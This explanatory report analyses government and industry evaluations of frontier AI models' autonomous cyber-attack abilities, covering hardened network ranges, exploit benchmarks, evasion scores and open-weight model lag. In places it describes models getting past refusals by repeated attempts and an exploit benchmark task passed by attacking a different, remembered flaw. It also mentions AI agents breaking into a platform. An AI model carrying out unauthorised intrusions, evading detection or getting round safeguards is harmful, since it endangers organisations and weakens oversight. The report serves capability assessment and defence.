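AISI's ranges have no defenders to watch the network or respond to an intrusion, and they lack the defensive software that many companies use. A model's failed attempts go unnoticed, and it is not penalized for actions that would set off security alerts, so it can try one idea after another until it runs out of tokens.

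Even light monitoring could change the results considerably. If each of the 32 steps carried a 2% risk that someone would detect and stop the attack, about 48% of otherwise successful attacks would fail (1 − 0.98³²). The real risk per step could be much lower or higher. It would depend on how noisily the model works, and the ranges don't penalise noise.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 gives some evidence on this from other tests. The testing company Irregular found that the model succeeded 98% of the time on its simulated network attacks and 92% on vulnerability research and exploitation tasks, but only 54% on evasion. Irregular also thought that weak operational security, roughly a failure to keep an attack hidden, was one of the things limiting the model in the real world. One of OpenAI's own 15 cyber range scenarios temporarily locks the model out if it triggers too many defences at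 once. GPT-5.5 passed that scenario, while GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex had failed it. However, OpenAI counts a scenario as passed if the model succeeds in at least one of 16 trials, so a pass doesn't show that the model can avoid detection reliably.

In both ranges, the model also starts with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to obtain, for example by tricking an employee or buying a stolen password. AISI's designers have built in a path from that starting point to the end. In a real company there may be no such path, or there may be several that nobody knows about. The built-in path guarantees that persistence can lead to success, and it makes The Last Ones partly a test of finding what the designers left there.

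Other test conditions make the scores understate what an attacker could do. AISI stopped each run at 100 million tokens, although Mythos Preview was still making progress and would probably have gone further. The models also worked alone, whereas a skilled criminal could step in when a model got stuck. That help might matter a great deal on a chain where one hard step blocks all the others. A run that ends early can also do damage, because by the middle of the chain a model has already stolen login details and moved between machines.

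AISI concluded that Mythos Preview can attack at least "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own, once directed to do so and given network access. AISI was more cautious about GPT-5.5, which had succeeded once at the time. According to OpenAI's system card, AISI said the result "may indicate" such a capability against small company networks with no active defences, minimal monitoring and slow responses. The joint British and American assessment used the stronger wording for Kimi K3, also after a single success.

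AISI declined to say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended network, because it had not tested one. Press coverage sometimes treated the lack of a test as a negative result. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* opens by reporting that AISI found the model unable to attack hardened networks reliably, though it later quotes AISI as saying it could not be sure either way. The conclusion that the model can attack weakly defended networks has direct support, since it repeatedly completed an attack on one, but the evidence comes from only two ranges. Companies' networks vary far more than these two, and AISI has not estimated how many are as exposed as The Last Ones.

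In April, AISI expected that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to separate the strongest models. By the summer, the leading American models averaged 28.5 of 32 steps on The Last Ones, which left little room to measure further progress. The institute has since built harder ranges in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes one of them, Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in.

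## Zero Energy, a hardened network with no planted way in

AISI designed Zero Energy, the hardest of its newer ranges, to keep attackers out, unlike The Last Ones, which it designed so that a persistent attacker could get through. Zero Energy simulates the IT network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. On 1 December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over the network in every run they completed.

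### What AISI changed

AISI built its earlier ranges around a chain of vulnerabilities and left out defensive software. It designed Zero Energy as a defender would, without planting a route to compromise. AISI's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), describes the network as threat-modelled, meaning that the designers considered who might attack it and how before choosing its protections.

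The range took five months to design, build and secure. AISI built it with SpecterOps, the security company that had helped with the earlier ranges. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on security, helped review the architecture, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026).

The network has separate areas for corporate work, administration and research. According to Zorz, its protections include single sign-on for staff, a dedicated workstation for administrators' most powerful accounts, and signed or encrypted internal traffic. It also runs endpoint protection, software that watches individual machines for signs of an attack and reacts automatically.

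AISI gave the models one goal, to gain administrative control of the research domain, and no guidance on how to reach it. They started with access to the network but no login details, and they had no internet access.

Leaving out the planted route made failures harder to interpret. AISI knew that a path through The Last Ones existed because it had put one there. It couldn't be sure that Zero Energy had one, so if every model had failed, the models might have been too weak or the network might have been secure. Two models' success showed that a path existed, which made a third model's failure evidence of that model's limits. The range was also new, so no model's training data could have included a solution.

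### The results

AISI tested three OpenAI models, released between July and November 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and an infrastructure fault cut a twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol, the oldest of the three, failed in every run.

| Model | Solved | 95% interval for the true rate | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
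| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74–100% | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 72–100% | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – | – |

The intervals use the same method as those for The Last Ones. Counting GPT-6 Astra's interrupted run as a failure would lower the bottom of its interval from 72% to about 62%. Either way, these are the most consistent cyber range results AISI has published. By comparison, the best model on The Last Ones, a weakly defended network, had succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts by the summer.

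GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). Many headlines used this time, but the median run took almost three times as long. Some journalists also contrasted the five hours with the five months spent building the test. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares building a test with passing it, and doesn't show how long human attackers would need.

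Both models' median runs and the fastest run cost roughly $10 an hour, so GPT-6.2 Astra was cheaper than its predecessor mainly because it finished sooner. KBY Technologies, a technology news and support site, argues in *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* that a price of $168 per success is unlikely to stop a motivated attacker. That seems right, although the figure covers only the use of the model, not the work of setting up an attack.

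A larger token budget doesn't explain the success either. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, fewer than the 100 million that AISI had allowed for each attempt at The Last Ones, an easier network. In April, Mythos Preview used all 100 million in most of its attempts at The Last Ones without finishing.

AISI considers Zero Energy significantly harder than The Last Ones but cannot say precisely how much harder. It had expected the range to stay difficult for some time. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote on X that the models "blew through" AISI's new evaluations the first time the institute tested them.

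### Original research by the models

The two Astra models formed hypotheses about the services they were attacking, designed experiments to test them, and combined what they learned from different systems. When they lacked a suitable tool, they built one or repaired an existing one. AISI calls this original security research and says it had not seen such behaviour in its ranges before.

The ranges themselves may be part of the reason. The Last Ones contains common weaknesses, so a model can finish it by recognising them and applying known techniques in the right order. Zero Energy had far fewer such weaknesses, so a capable model had more reason to experiment. But the difficulty of the range can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.6 Sol faced the same network and failed. The two Astra models must have been better at something the task required, whether that was the research itself or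 the persistence to finish it.

AISI says its results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models. The results show that the models can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal, which is one of the two ways to reach the threshold.

AISI's support counts for more than OpenAI's own assessment, since AISI is independent of OpenAI and has little reason to overstate the model's abilities. But OpenAI's definition refers to hardened targets in general, and Zero Energy is only one. The evidence from other tests is more mixed. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved none of Irregular's Elite challenges, the company's hardest tests on real software and hardware. AISI's result also doesn't show whether the model could reach the threshold the other way, through zero-days.

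Constantin dates AISI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra to 10–13 November, before the model's release. OpenAI published the model's system card, with the Critical rating, on 17 November. The public learned of AISI's result two weeks later.

### How much the test conditions weaken the result

The most important limitation is that no human or AI responder was defending the network. Its endpoint protection worked automatically, an improvement on The Last Ones, but nobody looked at alerts, disconnected machines or shut down accounts. AISI says the results therefore do not show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or cause harm on a live network.

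How much a security team would have changed depends partly on speed. Suppose that defenders have a 5% chance in each hour of noticing the attack and stopping it. The rate is invented, but it shows how the running time matters. The chance that they stop an attack lasting t hours is

1 − 0.95^t.

That comes to about 89% for GPT-6 Astra's median run of 42.6 hours, 55% for GPT-6.2 Astra's median of 15.4 hours, and 24% for the fastest run. A quicker model is therefore harder to stop even if it is no stealthier. The calculation assumes that the model would work at the same pace on a defended network, but it might have to slow down to stay hidden.

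The setup error, which matters less, gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. They still had no login details, but AISI says they effectively began from "assumed compromise", as if an attacker already had a foothold in the network. The runs are therefore poor evidence that either model could break in from outside.

They remain good evidence of what the models can do after that. Security testers often choose to begin from an assumed foothold. Models also began The Last Ones with access to the network, so the error doesn't make Zero Energy the easier test. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same head start and still failed. Accidental misconfigurations are also common in real networks, including ones that experts have reviewed.

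Two other conditions made the network less hardened than that word suggests. Zorz reports that AISI had switched off one group of built-in Windows protections because it did not work well with the range's virtual machines. The systems' security updates also dated from before September 2026, so they were at least two months behind when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

The missing protections are probably the more serious of these two conditions, because a careful company could have turned them on years ago. It is hard to say whether they would have stopped the models or only made them find another route. The outdated software is easier to excuse, because many real organisations take months to install updates. It would undermine the result only if the models relied on flaws that newer updates fix. AISI could settle both questions by repeating the runs on an updated network with every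 protection on.

The size of the network makes the result harder to generalise, though it is unclear whether it makes the result too high or too low. Zero Energy is smaller than most corporate networks and has no cloud services, which AISI calls unusual today. A model has less to explore and fewer systems to understand, but the range also lacks the neglected old equipment and real users that give attackers many of their openings. A large company might be more confusing for a model and still easier to break into. The evidence is weakest for companies that depend on cloud providers to manage logins and security, because the test included no such services.

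The goal was also narrow. The models had to gain administrative control of the research domain, which would let an attacker do a great deal of damage, but they did not have to steal data unnoticed or stay in the network afterwards.

Finally, AISI turned off the models' cyber safeguards, as in its other capability tests. This matters only when judging who could use the capability. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's restrictions, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests for disallowed cyber help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

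That percentage can't be converted into a success rate on Zero Energy. A 15-hour attack requires the model to keep complying, so an occasional refusal might be enough to stop it. But someone who found a reliable way around the safeguards could use it repeatedly until OpenAI noticed.

Thesis9 reports that OpenAI told *The Guardian* it had launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards for riskier requests and extra vetting for people who want broader access. Approved security specialists can get a more permissive version through a programme called Daybreak, under continued monitoring. AISI's test conditions are therefore far from those of an ordinary subscription, but somewhat closer to those available to a small group of vetted users.

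### Why the models may be capable of more

AISI describes its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". A better scaffold, a larger budget or a person steering the model could improve the results. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, although a criminal group would probably use people and models together.

The lack of internet access also handicapped the models in the range. A real attacker's model could look up documentation or download existing tools, but these models could use only what they already had or could build.

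GPT-5.6 Sol's failures don't establish that it is incapable of solving the range. AISI notes that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. The results do show a large difference between Sol and the two Astra models under the same conditions.

As with the longest capture-the-flag tasks, perfect scores also leave the upper limit of the two Astra models' ability open.

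### The NCSC's response

The NCSC responded the same day with a blog post by Peter Haigh, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. The post called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" and told organisations to reassess their risks, according to KBY Technologies. The NCSC considers any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier probably out of date.

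The agency warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation today. But it thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks. It was most concerned about organisations that do not meet Cyber Essentials, a government-backed standard for basic protections, or the more demanding Cyber Assessment Framework.

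This reading of the evidence is reasonable, because a model that can take over a network with many good protections can probably take over some with fewer, even allowing for the test's favourable conditions. The NCSC also knew the range well, having helped to review its design. The test can't show how large the proportion is, and the NCSC gave no figure.

The NCSC thought defenders could probably detect such attacks, but as KBY Technologies observes, detection helps only if they respond in time. The agency therefore asked organisations to monitor continuously for signs of compromise and to install security updates on internet-facing systems "within hours (rather than days)".

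Its advice has three priorities. The first is to expose fewer systems to the internet, and to know, maintain and monitor the ones that remain exposed. The second is to take old systems offline if nobody can scan, update or monitor them. The third is to strengthen the rest of the network with passkeys or multi-factor authentication, tested backups and rehearsed incident response plans.

The NCSC acknowledged that none of this advice is new, and it fits the real attacks the agency was seeing. A week earlier, the agency had reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September and said that none of the weaknesses involved were new, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attackers were often using cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to closed ones. So the original research that AISI saw in Zero Energy had not yet appeared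 in the attacks organisations were reporting to the NCSC.

The agency expects that to change. Based on AISI's estimate that open-weight models trail the frontier by four to six months, it concluded that they will probably gain comparable capabilities during 2027. GPT-6 Astra was released in early September 2026, so that lag would end between January and March 2027. Anyone could then run such a model without OpenAI's safeguards or monitoring.

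### AISI's next tests

The next version of Zero Energy will have two starting points, one outside the network and one with an existing foothold. This will fix most of the problem caused by the setup error, because AISI will be able to measure breaking in separately from moving around inside. AISI also expects to test frontier models from other companies. Until it does, the range's results can't be used to compare OpenAI's models with those of Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

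Keeping the tests hard enough will be difficult. Zero Energy took five months to build, and OpenAI released all three models in the comparison in about the same time. AISI says it has repeatedly had to raise its forecasts during 2026 and sees no evidence that the acceleration is slowing.

The existing range can still separate models that always succeed, since GPT-6.2 Astra needed little more than a third of its predecessor's time. A version with active defenders would also test whether the models can stay hidden, and whether a security team can find them in the 15 hours a typical run takes.

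## Tests on real software with ExploitBench and FrontierCyber

AISI's results on Zero Energy did not establish whether the two Astra models can find zero-days in widely used products and turn them into exploits. Benchmarks built on real software, such as browsers, databases and phone systems, test this more directly. Some give the model a known vulnerability and require only an exploit, while others set a goal and leave the model to work out how to attack the software.

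### CyberGym and known flaws

An earlier public benchmark, *CyberGym*, contains 1,507 known vulnerabilities from 188 software projects. In its main task, a model gets the program's code and a description of the flaw, and has to produce an input that triggers the flaw. The best combinations of model and scaffold succeeded about 20% of the time when the benchmark was released. Work on the benchmark also led to the discovery of 34 zero-days and 18 old patches that had only partly fixed a flaw.

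The 20% figure doesn't show how well current models perform. CyberGym's main strength is its size. With 1,507 tasks, chance alone would move a score of 20% by only about two percentage points either way. Its weakness is that a model only has to trigger the flaw, usually by crashing the program, which falls far short of taking control of it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists four public benchmarks in its cyber assessment, and CyberGym isn't one of them.

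### How ExploitBench grades an exploit

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), a benchmark by two researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, measures how far AI models can get in exploiting a flaw after triggering a crash. It uses 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that Chrome and several other browsers use to run JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages. V8 is hard to exploit, and Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for one of these flaws against the version in use, even though the flaws are already public. ExploitBench leaves V8's normal protections on but runs the engine outside the full browser.

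The model receives a description of the vulnerability, the vulnerable source code and the patch that fixed it. This realistically simulates an attacker who has read a published fix and wants to target people who haven't installed it, but it is very different from hunting for zero-days.

A model can reach up to 16 stages on each vulnerability. The table shows results for three models from the first published results, from May 2026. For each level, it gives the number of vulnerabilities, out of 41, on which each model reached at least one stage at that level.

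| What the model achieved | Stages | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the vulnerable code | 2 | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Triggered the flaw, for example with a crash | 3 | 37 | 27 | 24 |
| Gained some control inside the engine's protected memory | 4 | 35 | 13 | 12 |
| Gained some control outside it | 5 | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| Redirected the running program | 1 | 18 | 1 | 0 |
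| Achieved arbitrary code execution | 1 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The top row is weak evidence of cyber capability, because the patch shows the model where the vulnerable code is. Triggering the flaw is also easier than it looks, since many patches include a test that helps trigger it.

Each model had three attempts per vulnerability, and a stage counted if the model reached it in any attempt. An attempt could last up to 300 turns, where a turn is one round of reasoning followed by one use of a tool. Lee and Brumley limited turns rather than cost or time because companies' prices and server speeds vary for reasons unrelated to a model's ability.

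Software checks every stage, with no AI judge. It runs each check three times with fresh random values, and the model gets credit only if its work passes all three. This caught 429 submissions that relied on a fixed value. The rule also denies credit to exploits that work only some of the time, which a patient attacker might still find useful.

### From 18 vulnerabilities to all 41

Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public, was far ahead of the other models. None of the eight publicly available models achieved arbitrary code execution under the standard conditions. GPT-5.5 did so once, when Lee and Brumley ran it in Codex, OpenAI's scaffold. In one case, Mythos Preview carried out an approach that Lee and the original exploit's author had privately discussed and rejected as too complex to work reliably.

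The strongest models in the July test by UK AISI and CAISI averaged 20. OpenAI's September launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports scores of 100% for Astra, 78.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 70% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. OpenAI measured the Astra and Sol scores itself, with production safeguards off.

A percentage on ExploitBench is easy to misread, because it isn't the share of vulnerabilities that a model exploited. OpenAI gives each model five attempts at each vulnerability. It then scores the vulnerability as

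- 1, if any attempt achieved arbitrary code execution
- k/16 otherwise, where k is the number of different stages the model reached across the five attempts

and averages the results over all 41. A model that never achieved arbitrary code execution could in theory score as much as 15/16, or about 94%. Sol's 78.5% therefore doesn't reveal how many working exploits it produced. (Kimi K3 scored 32% in the British and American test without producing one.) Astra's 100% is clearer, since the only way to get it is to achieve arbitrary code execution on every vulnerability at least once.

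"At least once" leaves room for a fair number of failures. If a model had a 60% chance of success in each attempt at each vulnerability, its chance of a perfect score would be

(1 − 0.4⁵)⁴¹ ≈ 66%.

So the score alone doesn't show that Astra is reliable. OpenAI says Astra also got 100% at the lowest reasoning effort it tested, where the model thinks least before each step. That second perfect score makes a success rate as low as 60% less likely. The public leaderboard uses a stricter measure, which Epoch AI describes as the average share of stages a model reaches across attempts. A model that sometimes fails scores lower there than under OpenAI's method, so scores from the two shouldn't go on the same chart.

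### Vulnerabilities that became public after Astra's training

OpenAI also has doubts about the 100% result. The vulnerabilities are public, and a model's training data may have included published accounts of how to exploit some of them. This problem is called contamination.

The system card gives an unusually concrete example. In one task, Astra failed to build a working exploit from the vulnerability it had been assigned. It then recalled a different known vulnerability, sketched an exploit for that one and achieved arbitrary code execution anyway. (The assigned vulnerability has a 2023 identifier, so at least one task is slightly older than the 2024-or-later range that Lee and Brumley give.)

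Lee and Brumley had anticipated that models might copy published exploits. A copied exploit will often fail when the random values change, and the transcripts they checked showed models reasoning from the patch. They did see models using techniques remembered from training, much as a human specialist would, and they don't claim to have ruled out memorisation. OpenAI's example shows a different problem. The benchmark uses old versions of V8, which contain other flaws that are now public, and its final check apparently doesn't establish which flaw the model used.

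A related benchmark, ExploitGym, uses an AI judge to confirm that the model exploited the intended vulnerability. It has 869 challenges covering ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux operating system, and gives no partial credit. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 42.4% and Sol 30.3%. Lee and Brumley avoided AI judges because judges make mistakes, but their benchmark doesn't check which vulnerability the model exploited. ExploitGym also relies on known vulnerabilities, so it doesn't solve contamination either.

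To avoid this problem, OpenAI built a second set of 20 high-severity V8 vulnerabilities that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% on this set and Sol scored 5.5%.

The 39% and 100% scores don't seem to measure the same thing, so the gap between them doesn't show that Astra had memorised the other 61%. With 20 vulnerabilities, the share exploited at least once must be a multiple of 5%, which 39% is not. OpenAI describes the 39% as a rate of arbitrary code execution, so it is presumably an average over repeated attempts, whereas the 100% counts the best of five. If Astra had a 39% chance on every vulnerability, it would succeed at least once in five attempts on about 92% of them (1 − 0.61⁵). If it always succeeded on some and never on the rest, its best-of-five score would stay near 40%. The actual best-of-five score is probably somewhere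 in between.

The tasks in the second set are also harder. The model has to attack official Chrome releases for Linux as well as V8 itself, and OpenAI warns that some of the vulnerabilities may not allow arbitrary code execution. Contamination may well have raised the 100% score, but the second set can't be used to measure by how much.

It is better evidence for comparing the two models. In a footnote, OpenAI calls Sol's 5.5% an artefact of the 300-turn limit and gives 11.5% for a run in which Sol hit fewer limits. Astra's score is about seven times the first figure and a little over three times the second. Even the smaller gap is large, and memory of published exploits can't explain it.

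Astra also found and used two zero-days while working on the second set. This makes the score slightly harder to interpret, since the aim was to exploit the vulnerabilities supplied, but it also provides some evidence that Astra can find vulnerabilities itself.

Results on privately written software are similar. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what programs do without their source code, using 19 programs that the benchmark's developers wrote privately. OpenAI also ran this test itself, and Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in a single attempt, compared with 55.9% for Sol. Outsiders can download ExploitBench and, with suitable access to Astra, repeat OpenAI's test on it. The 20 newer vulnerabilities are in an internal OpenAI benchmark, so outsiders cannot currently check the 39% result.

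### FrontierCyber's open-ended goals

Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes challenges that give the model little help in attacking real phones, routers, databases, browsers and software libraries. The model gets a goal, such as reading a protected file or running code on a server, and a fixed starting position. Irregular plants no vulnerability and doesn't suggest where to look. The model proves it succeeded by retrieving a hidden value that only a real break-in would reveal.

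Some challenges use an older version of a product with a known vulnerability instead of requiring a zero-day, but the model still has to work out an exploit. Irregular labels these separately because they test a different skill, but the overall success rates combine both kinds.

It can even be unclear whether a vulnerability counts as known. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes an earlier evaluation in which Sol found a bug fix that developers had added to a program's public code 55 minutes before the test began. Sol identified the fix as probably security-related and solved the challenge about four hours into the test. Users didn't get the fix until the next release, four days later.

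Irregular tested Sol and Astra on the same set of 226 challenges:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| Challenges solved | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |

Astra solved about two and a half times as many challenges as Sol. Its largest gain was on the challenges labeled Easy, which still require breaking into a real product.

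The difficulty labels don't seem to match what models find hard, at least in the middle of the scale. Sol did about equally well on Easy, Medium and Hard challenges, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. The challenges have no planted flaw, so nobody knows in advance how hard each one is. Irregular predicts difficulty from features such as the product's defences and how closely other researchers have already examined its code. It accepts that a single prediction can be wrong and adjusts its estimates after seeing the results.

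The Elite level has only seven challenges, and Astra failed all of them. By the method used for the cyber ranges' confidence intervals, this result is compatible with a true success rate of up to 41% on challenges of that kind. Astra therefore doesn't solve such challenges routinely, but it may be able to solve some of them.

FrontierCyber changes as the products in it change. A zero-day becomes a known vulnerability once someone reports it, and a later update may remove it. Irregular therefore compares models only on the same version of the benchmark and at the same time. Sol, for example, solved 19 of 197 challenges (10%) in its original evaluation but 15% in the comparison with Astra, so comparing Astra's 38% with the older figure would overstate the improvement.

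Astra found a zero-day in the latest release of a widely used open-source database that let it run code on the server. On an up-to-date phone, it found a way for an app with permission only to read text messages to change or delete them. It also exploited a zero-day in a common browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, which confines a compromised web page. An attacker would normally need another exploit to get past the sandbox. Irregular is reporting the vulnerabilities to the companies and projects responsible for the software.

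Irregular estimates that, across all its tests, successful solutions cost about a third as much with Astra as with Sol. The estimate assumes both models have the same price per token, so it measures how much less text Astra needed.

### Long scenarios and single skills

Irregular's other two suites separate skills that FrontierCyber combines. *CyScenarioBench* describes multi-stage attacks based on real incidents but set in newly built environments that the company keeps private. Unlike AISI's early ranges, these environments include monitoring tools that react to the attacker, and some have simulated employees whom the model can try to deceive. Irregular concedes that simulations can't fully reproduce real defenders and users, and that its tools may miss small errors that build up over a long attack.

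Astra succeeded in 59% of its attempts at these scenarios, compared with 27% for Sol. It solved nine of the ten at least once, while Sol solved six. Ten scenarios is a small sample, but the average success rate more than doubled, and Irregular says one of the nine was a scenario that no earlier OpenAI model had solved.

The Atomic Challenges test one skill at a time. Irregular saw models go from almost no success on the hard ones in mid-2025 to roughly 60% by late autumn, as Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* recounts. Astra has now reached the maximum in two of the three areas:

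| Skill | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

Scores on evasion, which means avoiding detection by security tools, have hardly changed across three OpenAI models. GPT-5.5 scored 54%, and Sol scored 56% in its first evaluation and 51% in this one. Astra solved 20 of the 22 challenges at least once. It never failed in the other two areas, so the two challenges it couldn't solve must have been about evasion. Sol solved all 22 at least once in its first evaluation.

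This is the best published evidence that stealth lags behind the other skills, but it is thin. There are only 22 challenges across all three areas, and a model may behave differently in a long attack than in a short exercise. A success rate of about half is also still a risk for a company with weak monitoring.

### Whether Astra can break fully hardened products

Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets." The zero-day route to OpenAI's Critical threshold requires success against "many" hardened systems.

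Irregular says it "worked with OpenAI" on the evaluation and thanks the company for its commitment to testing. OpenAI calls the work third-party testing. Neither says who paid for it or whether OpenAI could comment on the report before publication. It is unclear which result OpenAI would have preferred, as it had already announced that Astra met the threshold. Irregular's finding on hardened targets gives that rating little support, but OpenAI still included it in the system card.

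OpenAI reports a different result from its own tests, in which Astra compromised a hardened browser and operating system. OpenAI's experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but gave the model no ideas or directions. Astra first compromised the browser after 29 hours. The experts then discovered that the version they had tested lacked some of the public release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its exploit to that release, which took another 12 hours. Astra compromised the operating system within 12 hours.

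The two findings can both be true. OpenAI let Astra use the web and up to 64 subagents (AI agents that work on parts of the task), whereas Irregular's tests had no public internet access. The targets also differed, and "hardened" has no agreed definition. If OpenAI's account is right, Astra can break at least two well-protected products when it has time and generous resources. Its failures in Irregular's tests suggest that it can't yet do so consistently.

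Two products may not count as "many". OpenAI has good reason to withhold their names while the vulnerabilities remain unpatched, but without the names, outsiders can't judge how hard the targets were. The public case that Astra meets the zero-day half of the threshold therefore depends heavily on OpenAI's own tests. The case for the other half, which concerns whole attacks, has independent support from Zero Energy.

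## How far open-weight models trail, by British and American measurements

The two Astra models are closed-weight, so OpenAI can monitor how people use them, block suspicious requests and ban accounts. A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up these options, because anyone can download the model, remove its safeguards, share copies and run it unmonitored. So far, open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones in cyber capability. That lag is roughly how long defenders have before attackers can use today's strongest capabilities without restrictions, and AISI describes it as preparation time.

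Some defenders have used this time well. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave access only to selected organisations, which went on to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to the Anthropic study *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Other organisations couldn't search their own systems with the model and had to wait for the repairs. Repairs protect people only once they install them, so nearly all of a lag of a few months can pass before most users are safe.

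An attacker may not need to remove the safeguards. In AISI's tests, V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, occasionally refused a task, but a few repeat attempts got past the refusal. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but never refused any of ten exploit-development tasks that gave no sign of a malicious purpose. CAISI considers these results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it tested the model without modifying its weights.

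Open weights help defenders too. An organisation can run the model on its own machines without sending confidential code to anyone, and no provider can change or withdraw it. Hugging Face, an AI model-sharing platform that OpenAI's agents broke into in July 2026, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

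### AISI's comparison of July 2026

AISI measures how far an open-weight model lags by finding the closed model that performs most like it and counting the months between their release dates. In July 2026, AISI published results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which it had chosen as the likely leaders among open-weight models at their release. It tested both on 70 of its narrow tasks, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and on The Last Ones.

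| Model | Closest match on narrow tasks | Lag | Result on The Last Ones | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | 4 months | As far as Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months | Below Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | More than 7 months |

AISI summarises this as a lag of 4 to 7 months. That range leaves out V4-Pro's result on the network, where it did worse than a model seven months older that hadn't been the strongest cyber model even when it was new.

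GLM-5.2's match with Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks looks solid. The two performed similarly at all four difficulty levels, and the closest closed models stayed the same when AISI used its full suite of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens per task. V4-Pro's match is less precise. Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research, reads AISI's chart as placing V4-Pro somewhere between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. That would mean a lag of five to eight months.

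AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges, although the other ranges gave broadly similar results. The difference between a four-month and a seven-month lag may also be due to a single obstacle. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, where it stalled. Opus 4.6 went on to average 16 steps.

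AISI had previously measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in internal evaluations of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It has not published those evaluations, so outsiders can't check them, and the newer estimate is based on two models. The two ranges also overlap slightly. A narrowing is still the most likely interpretation, especially since American tests also suggest one.

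A lag in months can be converted into a difference in capability. If the 80% time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, a lag of L months means that the best closed models can handle tasks

2^(L/4.7)

times as long as the best open ones can. A lag of 6 to 10 months gives a factor of about 2.4 to 4.4, and a lag of 4 to 7 months gives about 1.8 to 2.8. However, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had jumped well above the trend in April. GLM-5.2 had caught up with the frontier as it stood before that jump, so the real difference in June was larger than this formula suggests. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump.

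### The price of a run

Open-weight models were also much cheaper than the closed models they matched. AISI calculated the cost in two ways, using the developers' advertised prices.

| Comparison | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| 100-million-token range run | Opus 4.6: $85 | GLM-5.2: $46 |
| 100-million-token range run | Opus 4.5: $85 | V4-Pro: $1.19 |
| Per task, on tasks both always solved | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
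| Per task, on tasks both always solved | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | V4-Pro: $0.28 |

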